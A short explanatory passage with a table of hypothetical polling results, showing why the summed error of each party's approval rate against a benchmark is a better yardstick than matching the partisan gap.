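The relevant measure is how far each party's approval rate is from the benchmark. The table shows two hypothetical results for the landlord response.

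| | Democrats who approve | Republicans who approve | Gap | Sum of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 70% | 50% | 20 points | |
| Old method | 76% | 40% | 36 points | 16 points |
| New method, first possible result | 72% | 47% | 25 points | 5 points |
| New method, second possible result | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 20 points |

The first result is better, even though its gap is still five points too wide. In the second result, the gap is right only because the two errors cancel.
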